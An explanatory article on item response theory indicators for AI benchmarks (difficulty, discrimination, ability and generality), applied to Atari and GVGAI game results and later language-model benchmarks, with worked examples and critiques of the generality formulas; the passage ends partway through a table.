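# Difficulty, discrimination, ability and generality: Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's indicators for AI benchmarks

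## What the four indicators are and where they came from

An AI benchmark is a set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. In 2018 Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo, computer scientists at the Universitat Politècnica de València, proposed four numbers for describing the results. Each problem has a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones. Each system has an ability and a generality. Generality is high when a system succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is, and fails beyond it. Their paper, *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (2020), calculates the four numbers for two collections of video games.

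The usual way to sum up a benchmark is to average each system's scores, and the average loses something. Take four invented agents ("agent" here means any AI system or method under test). Each plays six games, which run from easiest to hardest, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Game 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
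| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

B and C each win half of their games. B wins only the three easiest, so it would probably win a new game that was just as easy. C wins the easiest game and two harder ones, including one that A, the best player in the table, loses, but it loses two games that B wins. Perhaps C has some trick that happens to suit games 4 and 6. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo illustrate this difference in generality with calculators. Nobody would call a calculator general if it could multiply only even numbers, but an ordinary pocket calculator is general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers with too many digits for it to handle.

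All four indicators start from a results table with a row for each agent and a column for each problem, or "item" in the language of testing. Averaging a row makes sense only if scores on different items are comparable, perhaps after giving the important items more weight. Where they are not comparable, evaluators count wins and losses between pairs of agents, or rank them. None of these methods uses the fact that some items are harder than others. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo argue that an agent that did well on hard items and badly on easy ones would be "a strange specimen", and that a good summary should show this. They are not asking for hard items to count for more.

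### Item response theory and its two curves

Item response theory, or IRT, is a family of statistical models from educational testing. An examiner with a pile of marked answer sheets wants to know how good each pupil is and how hard each question was, and can observe neither directly. IRT treats both as hidden quantities and ties them to the chance of a right answer. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo put agents in the place of pupils and games in the place of questions, and used the version with two parameters for each item:

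P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the agent's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is the item's discrimination, and exp is the exponential function. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so they share one scale. When they are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the agent has an even chance of success, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which an agent succeeds half the time. With a = 1, an agent one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and an agent one unit below it 27%. With a = 3, the same two agents succeed 95% and 5% of the time, so a win or a loss is strong evidence about which of them was playing. If a is zero, every agent has the same chance. If a is negative, weaker agents do better than stronger ones, and both game collections contain a few items like that.

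The scale has no natural unit. Many IRT models assume that abilities follow a normal distribution, so an ability of 0 is roughly average among the agents in the table and 2 is well above average. Adding or removing agents can therefore change every agent's scores, which makes the indicators population-dependent.

A fuller version of the formula has a third item parameter for guessing. A pupil who knows nothing has a 25% chance of correctly answering a multiple-choice question with four options, and the guessing parameter sets the bottom of the curve at that level. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo leave it out because a player who presses buttons at random can expect to do poorly in a video game.

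The formula gives two curves. The item characteristic curve plots the chance of success on one item against ability. When a is positive, the curve is S-shaped and rises from near 0 to near 1. Difficulty sets where along the ability axis it rises, and discrimination sets how steeply (the slope at the midpoint is a/4). The second curve plots one agent's chance of success against item difficulty, and it falls as difficulty increases. Psychometricians call this a person characteristic curve, and Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo rename it the agent characteristic curve. One can draw it from the formula, or directly from the results table by grouping items of similar difficulty and plotting the agent's average score in each group.

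The second method can show differences that an average hides. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016), in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, used medical records on heart disease to draw such curves for classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. One classifier, a nearest-neighbour method that labels each case based on the most similar known cases, got 93% right overall. Of the nine classifiers plotted, it was the best on easy and medium cases but the second worst on the hardest.

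### Why the authors call the indicators dual

Difficulty is the point where the item curve crosses 50%, and ability is the point where the agent curve does. The item curve also has a slope, but standard IRT has no equivalent for the agent curve. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo explain this gap most plainly in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), the preliminary version of the paper. The two-parameter model gives two indicators for the item and only one for the agent, so they add generality as the fourth. Generality is highest when the agent's curve drops vertically, meaning that the agent succeeds on every item up to some difficulty and fails on every harder one.

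The IRT formula alone cannot produce the fourth indicator, generality. If all items have the same discrimination, the formula gives every agent a curve of the same shape, shifted left or right according to ability, so any difference in steepness between agents has to come from their actual scores.

The invented table shows how closely discrimination and generality depend on each other. Without agent C, each remaining agent wins every game up to some point and none after it, and every game that anybody wins separates stronger agents from weaker ones. Games 1 to 3 divide A and B from D, and games 4 and 5 divide A from the other two. With C included, a mid-table agent wins game 6 while the best agent loses it, so a single specialised agent makes that game poor at separating strong agents from weak ones. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo make the general claim that if all agents had maximum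 generality, all items would have maximum discrimination, and vice versa. The symmetry is looser in the arithmetic, because discrimination comes from the fitted model, whereas generality is calculated separately from how widely an agent's scores vary among items of similar difficulty.

### The two game benchmarks

Earlier landmarks in AI were mostly victories by one system at one task, such as chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. By the 2010s researchers were more often testing many systems on many tasks, and games had become a popular source of tasks. *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) described a series of new platforms for such tests, most of which let an agent observe, act and collect rewards. Item response theory (IRT) estimates many parameters, so it needs results from many systems on many tasks. Two of the game benchmarks had results from enough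 agents to use it.

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented the first of them in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as a testbed for AI methods that are not built for any one domain. It connects a program to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The program sees what a human player sees, a screen of 210 by 160 coloured pixels that refreshes 60 times a second. Scores are not comparable across games, since 10,000 points may be a poor result in one and 50 a good result in another. Researchers therefore usually rescale them so that 0 stands for random play and 100 for human level. The benchmark became popular after Mnih and colleagues published a paper in 2015 on DQN, a neural network that learned to play from the screen and did better than humans at many of the games.

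Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo gathered the Atari results from the literature because no single contest had produced them. They collected about 40 techniques from about a dozen papers, on the 49 games that most papers had in common. They dropped papers that did not cover all 49, as well as near-duplicate results, which correlated above 0.99 with others. They also excluded methods that try out moves in a copy of the game before choosing one, since a person at the console cannot do that. Many of the remaining techniques are variants of DQN, so the Atari population is more a group of related techniques than a cross-section of AI.

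The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) tests programs on games their makers have not seen, to stop entrants from tailoring them to a few well-known games. The games are two-dimensional and include arcade classics, puzzles and shooters. Each program receives an abstract description of the game's state rather than a picture, along with a simulator in which it can play forward to see where a move leads. These rules favour planning, and methods based on Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, did well. Still, no program dominated, because different programs were best at different games.

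The GVGAI data come from the 2015 contest, in which 23 programs played 49 games. Every game has five levels, and every program tried each level five times, for 28,175 attempts in all, each ending in a win or a loss. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo treat each level as a separate item, which gives them far more items than the Atari table has. GVGAI also covers a wider variety of algorithms than the Atari data, so the researchers use it when they try to explain an agent's generality by how the agent works.

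The two tables measure different skills, roughly learning from the screen in one and planning with a simulator in the other, and Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn against pooling results from contests with different rules. Both tables are also dated. CodeSOTA's *Atari Games*, an online list of benchmark results, credits Agent57 in 2020 with the first better-than-human scores on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. A difficulty estimated from the agents of 2018 depends on those agents as well as on the games.

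### Earlier work and publication

Hernández-Orallo's earlier work graded tasks without reference to a population of agents. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an "anytime intelligence test" for any system, biological or artificial, whatever its speed or ability. The examiner can stop the test at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The tasks adapt to the examinee's level. They graded the tasks using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a given object, so a task's grade does not depend on who has attempted it. They mentioned IRT as a promising tool for choosing questions. But they rejected the idea of a machine IQ, arguing that a human quotient compares a person with others of the same species at the same stage of development, and that AI systems form no such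 group.

The 2018 paper measures AI systems against a population of AI systems, an approach that its second author, Hernández-Orallo, had good reasons to distrust. The motive was practical, because theoretical measures of difficulty would take a very large amount of computing for games like these, and simple features such as a game's size or the number of characters in it are poor guides to how hard it is. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe deriving difficulty from the tasks as the "more principled alternative".

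IRT entered this line of research through machine learning. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) already sets out the item curve with agents as the test-takers. In 2015 Prudêncio, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Usó tried IRT on classifiers, using individual examples from a dataset as the items. The classifiers were all random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and they differed only in the number of trees. Forests with more trees had higher ability, and the results were smooth and unsurprising.

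The 2016 study by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues was a harder test. It used 128 classifiers from 15 families, plus seven artificial ones, including one that was always right and one that was always wrong. In one toy dataset of 200 examples, the researchers deliberately added 10% noise. Exactly the 20 noisy examples had negative discrimination, which is good evidence that the indicator can pick out defective items. But with those examples in the data, many ordinary classifiers received a higher ability than the one that was always right, because IRT counts success on an item with negative discrimination against the test-taker. After the researchers removed them, the always-right classifier ranked first and the always-wrong one last. *Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, 2019) later treated classifiers at greater length.

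Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo moved to games in August 2017, when they applied IRT to the Atari results in a paper for EGPAI, a workshop in Melbourne on evaluating general-purpose AI. The paper's title mentions only difficulty and discrimination. Generality, the fourth indicator, is the main novelty of their 2018 work. The idea draws heavily on Hernández-Orallo's book about evaluating natural and artificial intelligence, *The Measure of All Minds* (Cambridge University Press, 2017). The book puts the difficulty of tasks at the centre of measurement, and the two researchers cite it for the claim that generality makes sense only in relation to difficulty, which is the basis of their indicator.

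They released the preliminary report in November 2018, after *IEEE Transactions on Games* had accepted the paper. The journal printed it in June 2020, in volume 12, issue 2. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the journal version with "Analyze" in the title. The argument and formulas are the same in both versions, including the definition of generality, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later revised in 2021. The report has extra material, such as a set of synthetic agents and the names of the Atari games that the authors had to leave out of the fit. Their code and data are public on GitHub.

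## Estimating difficulty, discrimination and ability from a results table

The two-parameter model works on passes and fails, so Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo first choose whose results to compare and what counts as a pass. They then drop the items that no curve can fit, estimate the model's parameters from the remaining items with standard software, and check the fit.

### From scores to passes and fails

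Agents in one table should have played by the same rules. The Atari table therefore leaves out methods with access to a simulator, but it still mixes two starting conditions. Some papers start each game from its usual opening and others from a position that a human player had reached, so a method such as Double DQN appears more than once. The competition data came ready-made from a single contest.

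An Atari agent passes a game if it scores at least as high as the human reference player. A competition program passes a level if it wins at least as often as it loses, so it needs three wins in five attempts.

The human score is harder to reach in some games than in others. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists a standard set of reference scores. In Krull the human scored 2,665.5 points and a random player 1,598, whereas in Private Eye the human scored 69,571.3 and the random player 24.9. Every method in the 2018 table passed Krull and failed Private Eye. A game's difficulty on this scale therefore depends partly on how good the human tester was at it. Pass/fail scoring also ignores margins, so an agent just short of human level gets the same result as one that plays at random.

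If every agent passes an item, any sufficiently low difficulty fits the results equally well, and if every agent fails it, any sufficiently high difficulty does. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo dropped eight Atari games for this reason, which left 41. No method reached human level in Alien, Asteroids, Bowling, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man or Private Eye, and every method did in Krull. In the competition, 154 of the 245 levels remained. The explanation for the missing 91 is incomplete, because the preliminary report lists only 11 games with levels dropped for this reason, and those games have only 55 levels in total.

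The hardest Atari games, those that no agent passed, have no difficulty value, so the highest values are for games that at least one agent passed.

### Fitting the curves

If the agents' abilities were known, estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination would be straightforward, and so would the reverse. Neither is known at the start. Birnbaum's method, which dates from the 1960s, gets round this by alternating:

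1. Give each agent a provisional ability, such as its number of passes.
2. Treat those abilities as correct and find the difficulty and discrimination that make each item's passes and fails most probable.
3. Treat those item values as correct and find each agent's most probable ability.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new abilities, and stop when the fit is good enough or after a fixed number of rounds.

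Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used ltm, a package for the statistical language R. The package runs up to 1,000 rounds of estimation and calculates the item values by averaging over a distribution of possible abilities, instead of using one provisional ability value per agent.

Step 3 has a consequence that is easy to miss. Write R for an agent's result on an item (1 or 0) and P(θ) for the model's chance of a pass. The best-fitting θ is the one at which

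Σ a·R = Σ a·P(θ),

with both sums running over all items. The right-hand side rises with θ and is the same function for every agent that played every item. Agents therefore rank by the left-hand side, which is their number of passes weighted by discrimination. Difficulty helps to turn that total into a position on the scale, but it has no effect on the order. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo present ability as a measure that takes difficulty into account, and they write that an agent good at hard games and bad at some easy ones can score higher than its opposite. In this model that happens only if the hard games also have the higher discriminations.

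In both results tables, ability ranked the agents almost exactly as the average score did, so the weighting hardly affected the order. Ability does add a scale on which the gap between a winner and a runner-up can be interpreted relative to the other entrants.

In the last step, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compared the observed results for each item with those the model predicts. They also recommend refitting from different starting values to see whether the estimates agree. They discarded nothing because of either check, but with only 23 results per competition level, the comparison would catch only gross misfits.

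### Reading the fitted values

The Atari difficulties run from about −10.5 to 8.22 and the discriminations from −0.64 to 58.27. In the competition, the difficulties run from −29.58 to 84.53 and the discriminations from −0.19 to 123.22. Abilities in both tables lie roughly between −3 and 3, so many of these difficulties are far from any agent's ability.

Difficulty alone doesn't determine how well a game separates agents of different ability. H.E.R.O. has a difficulty of 7.44 and a discrimination of 0.52. For an agent with an ability of 2, a(θ − b) is 0.52 × (2 − 7.44), or −2.83, and the chance of a pass is 1 / (1 + exp(2.83)), about 6%. For an agent with an ability of 3, the chance is about 9%. Seaquest has a difficulty of 2.11 and a discrimination of 19.3, so the same agents have chances of about 11% and almost 100%. Seaquest separates the two agents far better than H.E.R.O. does, even though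 H.E.R.O. is harder for both.

Putting the published values of eight Atari games into the formula gives these chances for a weak, an average and a strong agent:

| Game | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | θ = −3 | θ = 0 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotank | −10.52 | 0.19 | 81% | 88% | 93% |
| Boxing | −2.65 | 1.45 | 38% | 98% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 2.11 | 19.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| H.E.R.O. | 7.44 | 0.52 | 0% | 2% | 9% |
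| Centipede | −6.50 | −0.41 | 19% | 7% | 2% |
| Venture | −5.16 | −0.64 | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Video Pinball | 2.54 | −0.29 | 83% | 68% | 47% |
| Tennis | 8.22 | −0.13 | 81% | 74% | 66% |

Robotank has the lowest difficulty, yet an average agent is more likely to pass Boxing. Difficulty is the ability at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing, and Robotank's curve is so flat that it falls to 50% only at an ability far below any real agent's.

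The same thing produces the difficulty of 84.53 shared by two competition levels, iceandfire.1 and catapults.0. Both have a discrimination of 0.04, so a program's chance of passing rises only from about 3% at θ = −3 to about 4% at θ = 3. With a discrimination of 1 and the same 3% chance at θ = 0, the difficulty would have been about 3.4. One program in 23 is about 4%, so my best guess is that a single program of middling ability passed both levels.

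Very large discriminations are similarly suspect. Asterix has a discrimination of 58.27, which means that an agent's chance of passing rises from 27% to 73% over 0.03 units of ability. A sample of 40 agents is too small to support that precision. When every agent above some ability passes and every agent below it fails, a steeper curve always fits at least as well, so the estimated discrimination depends largely on where the software stops.

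Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, deal with this by limiting difficulty to between −2 and 2 and discrimination to between 1/15 and 15. Another remedy would be to publish an average agent's chance of success next to each difficulty.

### Items that weaker agents pass

Four Atari games and six competition levels have negative discriminations, which reverses their difficulty scale. For these, the formula gives agents with ability below the stated difficulty a better-than-even chance of passing. Tennis has the highest difficulty of the 41 Atari games, above every agent's ability, yet even a strong agent has a predicted two-in-three chance of passing. Venture's difficulty of −5.16 would normally indicate an easy game, but an average agent has a predicted 4% chance.

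Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that these items are anomalous, but they still interpret a higher difficulty value as meaning a harder item. They call factorymanager.3 (difficulty 20.9, discrimination −0.15) the third most difficult competition level, although the formula gives an average program a 96% chance of passing it.

A plausible explanation for Tennis is that a passive agent does better than one that is learning to play, because scoring points takes fairly elaborate play but an agent that never serves cannot lose many. In that case the pass mark rewards the wrong behaviour. In other cases the item may be fine, but the strong agents may all lack a skill it requires. Or the item may be the only one of its kind in the benchmark, in which case Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest adding more like it. They are wary of automatically deleting any of these items, since that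 would make the agents look more consistent than they are.

Evidence from the same competition supports that caution. Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, ran 27 agents on 108 games, with nearly four million playthroughs. Scores on one group of games had a strong negative correlation with scores on all the others. These games give rewards only near the end, while most of the others reward each step towards the goal. They measure something different, and nothing suggests that they are broken. Stephenson and colleagues also found that they could make nearly any agent come first by choosing a suitable set of games. In an IRT fit, the more common kind of game will largely determine what "ability" means, and the rarer kind will have low or negative discriminations.

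With exam-style questions, a defect is the more likely explanation. Land and Bikel used results from 114 large language models to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks. When they listed the items with the lowest two-parameter discriminations, 95% of the top 100 were mislabelled, but only 72.5% of the top 200. Their own indicator reached 95% for the top 200. It compares two explanations of each item, one in which the strongest models end up giving the answer in the key and one in which they end up giving a different answer. The check is partly circular, because strong language models also judged which items were mislabelled. However, Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand and found plain errors, some copied from older benchmarks.

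### How many agents the method needs

All these values depend on the population of agents, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge. They find it odd that an agent's ability at a single-player game should change because another agent is added. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. If the table includes enough copies of an agent that is good only at a pocket of hard problems, which are easy to add with software, the ordinary agents eventually become the unusual ones. One partial safeguard is to include agents whose order is known in advance, such as random forests with different numbers of trees.

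The 2021 paper, which shares both authors with the games study, also recommends, as a rule of thumb, at least 20 items and far more than 200 agents. The Atari table has about 40 agents and the competition 23. Even a pass rate is imprecise with so few agents. If 12 of 23 programs pass a level, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and the model estimates two numbers from those 23 results. I trust the broad contrast between Seaquest and H.E.R.O., but not the order of two games with similar values.

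Similarities between agents reduce the effective number of agents further. The Atari table leaves out only agents whose scores correlate above 0.99 with another agent's. Land and Bikel set their limit at 0.8, although they compared passes and fails rather than scores.

Language models have made large samples possible. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses about 6,480 open models for each subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Some studies still use small samples. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 questions from the results of 12 models. Their neural-network method ranked those models identically on two halves of the test data. This is limited evidence for the method, because they had deliberately mixed four weak models with eight strong ones, and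 splitting the test data does not show what would happen with 12 other models.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation methods under 18,000 simulated conditions, including one from the classical family that ltm belongs to. The methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a normal distribution. The classical methods could instead become too slow to run. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about the games study, although that study's DQN variants are few and probably clustered.

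### New agents, and agents that pass everything

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo advise organisers to publish the item values and hold them fixed, so that estimating a new agent's ability takes only step 3 instead of the whole fit. Two editions of a contest can share values for the games they have in common. Organisers should refit when the population of agents has changed a good deal.

Fixed item values also allow adaptive testing, in which each agent gets items suited to its level. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this to language models, on the grounds that a question too hard to reveal anything about a weak model may be informative about a strong one.

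The population of Atari agents changed very quickly. Agent57, described in Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues' *Agent57* (2020), beat human level on every game. If it were scored with the 2018 item values, it would pass all 41 games, but its passes on the four games with negative discriminations would lower its estimated ability. A hypothetical agent that failed only those four games would rank higher. The same problem arose in the 2016 study of classifiers, with its always-right classifier. If the four games are removed, Agent57 still passes every remaining game, so no finite ability is high enough. A program can still report a number by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution, but that number depends more on the assumption than on Agent57's performance.

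Refitting the model with Agent57 in the table would bring back the seven games that all the earlier agents failed. But if Agent57 were the only agent to pass them, all seven would have the same results and so the same estimated difficulty. If every agent in the table were as good as Agent57, they would all pass every game, and there would be no variation in the results to fit.

Whether an agent passes also depends on how long it has trained, so each entry in a results table represents a method with a particular amount of training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, a 2022 paper, reports that Agent57 scored about 3,094 points in Alien after a billion frames of play and about 252,890 after 90 billion. The human reference score is 7,127.7. MEME, a newer agent in the same comparison, scored about 41,049 after 200 million frames.

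Researchers still use Atari games in 2026, mostly with other measures or other players. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares agents on ten challenging games by how far they score above or below the human reference, a margin that a pass mark doesn't record. *AtariBench* (2026) uses 20 games to test vision-language models, which take images and text as input, and pauses the game while the model decides what to do. The human pass mark can still separate some agents. In *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the agent JAT reaches 7.72 times human level in Boxing but only 0.17 times in Alien and 0.37 times in Tennis.

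### One ability or several

The model gives each agent a single ability, and Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo report no test of whether one is enough. Language models are better suited to such a test because there are far more of them.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten ordinary capability benchmarks. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests a possible reason: language models all start from the same training task, predicting internet text. The agents in the Atari table may also be alike, since many are relatives of DQN. If so, a single ability fits their results partly because of that similarity, and it might stop fitting if a different kind of agent were added.

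Safety tests do not follow this pattern. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, is a version of IRT that allows several abilities. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The analysis found two main abilities, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety, and repeating it produced the same two. BBQ, a test of social bias that usually counts as a safety benchmark, correlated 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies IRT to safety benchmarks that cover compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, contextual harm and truthfulness, and uses the ability estimates to look for structure within safety.

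WMDP, another of the 16, shows that questions measuring a second ability can look defective. Its questions cover dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model scores well by refusing or not knowing the answer. Its scores correlate −0.89 with general reasoning. In a one-ability fit dominated by reasoning tests, most WMDP questions would probably get negative discriminations, and an evaluator who deleted every item with a negative discrimination would discard most of a benchmark that was working as intended.

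The extra detail helps with individual questions more than with rankings. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers that Ai2 had held back, against 70% for a simple method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. That comparison does not show how much the second ability contributed, since a one-ability IRT model would also account for question difficulty. The plain average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by how they would do on unseen questions. Ai2 cautions that all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier and that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different abilities.

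## Calculating how general a system is

The two calculators from the earlier example, one limited to short numbers and the other to even ones, could get the same score on a suitable set of multiplications. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at which problems each one gets wrong. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo attribute a system's failures to limited resources if they occur only beyond some level of difficulty. If it fails on one recognisable kind of problem, including easy ones, they suspect it has specialised.

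Asking for success only up to some difficulty also helps answer the objection that the no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general systems. According to these theorems, no method beats any other on average over all possible problems, assuming, roughly, that every problem is equally likely. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo reply that this assumption fails if very hard problems are rarer than easy ones. The assumption also poorly describes games that people designed for other people to play.

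### Regularity

The simplest candidate measure of generality is regularity, the inverse of the variance of an agent's scores over all items. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, compares two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, with a variance of 0.002 and therefore a regularity of 500. The other has four perfect scores and a zero, which gives a variance of 0.16 and a regularity of 6.25.

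The first agent does look more general if the five tasks are equally hard. But if the zero came on a task far harder than the rest, it is weak evidence of specialisation. Oddly, an agent that fails everything has the same infinite regularity as one that always succeeds, because neither agent's results vary.

If results are recorded only as passes and fails, an agent that passes a proportion p of the items has a variance of p(1 − p), so its regularity follows from its average and adds no information. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo therefore go back to finer scores than the passes and fails they used to fit difficulty. They standardise these scores and then map them to the range from 0 to 1. Agents with similar averages can then differ in regularity. In the Atari table, two variants of DQN, PRIOR and PRIOR.DUEL, have similar scores and abilities, but PRIOR is more regular, with a variance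 of only 0.05.

### The 2020 formula

The 2020 measure of generality brings difficulty in. The evaluator sorts the items into groups of similar difficulty, calculates the variance of the agent's scores within each group, adds up the variances and inverts the sum:

generality = 1 / Σ σ²(h)

where σ²(h) is the variance in difficulty group h. Suppose three new invented agents play twelve games, four at each of three levels of difficulty:

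| Agent | Easy wins | Medium wins | Hard wins | Average | Regularity | 2020 generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.33 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

A group with two wins in four has a variance of 0.25, and a group with all wins or all losses has a variance of 0. A's variances therefore add up to 0.25 and B's to 0.75. The measure works so far, because A, which wins the easy games, gets a higher value than B, which wins half the games in each group.

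Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo write that with binary answers generality has no "extra degree of freedom", because the other parameters already account for it. This is true of regularity but not of the grouped measure that the same paper introduces. A and B, for example, have only wins and losses, with the same average and the same regularity, yet their generality differs by a factor of three.

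Agent C is a more serious problem because it loses every easy game and wins every hard one, yet gets the same generality as A. The variance within a group depends on how much the scores differ from each other, not on whether they are high or low, so swapping the easy and hard groups doesn't change the sum. For a similar reason, an agent that scores exactly 0.5 on every game gets infinite generality, although its curve is flat. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo are right that a vertical drop in the curve gives the maximum value, but other curves do too.

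Generality also depends on how the games are grouped. If A's two medium wins came on the easier two of the four medium games, dividing the twelve games into six groups of two would raise A's generality from 4 to infinity. B's would drop from 1.33 to 0.67 if it won one game in each pair, because there are more variances to add. With a single group, the measure is just regularity. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recommend using as many groups as the data allow, provided that each has enough items for a stable variance. The values are comparable only between agents graded with the same groups.

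### Generality in the two game tables

Two programs from the GVGAI competition show that a system can be high on regularity or generality without being high on both. AIJim, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, has high generality and low regularity, while NovTea has high regularity but only medium to low generality. NovTea adapts a planning technique called Iterated Width, with pruning rules tuned to outperform tree search on these games. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo think the difference comes from the methods, since AIJim's approach also does well in related domains and NovTea's is tuned to these games. That's plausible, but they explained the results after seeing them, and the explanation covers only two of the 23 programs.

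To compare all the agents, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo replaced the formula with a different quantity, the slope of an agent's curve at the point where its mean score is 0.5. A steeper fall counts as more general. The slope distinguishes A from C, whose curve rises, and it is zero for a flat curve, where the formula gives infinite generality. The published correlations seem to be based on the slope, so the formula's problem with agents like C probably did not affect them.

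Generality in this sense correlates with regularity at 0.62 for Atari and 0.40 for the competition. Ability and regularity correlate at −0.68 and −0.84, respectively. Much of this negative correlation is a result of arithmetic rather than a sign that the strongest agents are the most specialised. An agent that loses nearly everywhere has low variance because its scores are all close to zero, and the variance grows as it starts to win some games.

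Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo care most about the correlation between ability and generality, which is −0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition. They draw from it the "reassuring insight" that losing generality contributed little to progress on the two benchmarks. But the samples, 40 Atari agents and 23 competition programs, are too small to be very reassuring. Rough 95% intervals run from −0.45 to 0.16 for Atari and from −0.44 to 0.39 for the competition. Both results are therefore consistent with a moderate trade-off between ability and generality, and the competition result is also consistent with a moderate positive correlation. The real uncertainty is larger, because these intervals treat the agents as independent and many of the Atari agents are variants of one method.

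The correlations compare stronger agents with weaker ones, and the competition programs all date from the same year, so the correlations don't measure progress directly either. The tables support the narrower claim that stronger agents showed no clear tendency to be more specialised.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo say that they used at least four groups of at least ten items each and left out items with negative discrimination. For the Atari games, these statements seem to conflict. Four groups of ten need 40 games, but only 41 games had fitted values, and four of those had negative discrimination, which leaves 37. Perhaps the researchers formed the groups first and filtered afterwards, or perhaps one group fell short. The filtering matters more than the three missing games because, as the researchers warn, removing items with negative discrimination makes agents look more consistent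 than they are.

### The 2021 revision

A formula that separates A from C already existed when the games paper came out. Hernández-Orallo had set it out in *I.G.* in March 2018, eight months earlier, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2021. It works from the agent characteristic curve. Write ψ(h) for the agent's average success on items of difficulty h, where h starts at zero. The calculation then has three steps:

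1. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
2. M weights each success by its difficulty: M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh.
3. Spread is √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1 / spread.

If an agent succeeds at everything up to difficulty Ψ and at nothing beyond it, the average difficulty of its successes is Ψ/2, so M is Ψ²/2, the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. Moving a success from an easy item to a hard one doesn't change the area but raises M, so the spread increases.

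For the invented agents, let each level of difficulty be one unit wide, so that easy games run from 0 to 1, medium ones from 1 to 2 and hard ones from 2 to 3. All three agents have a capability of 1.5. For A, M is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0 × 2.5, or 1.25, where 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are the midpoints of the levels. The full results are:

| Agent | Capability (Ψ) | M | Spread | 2021 generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
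| A | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
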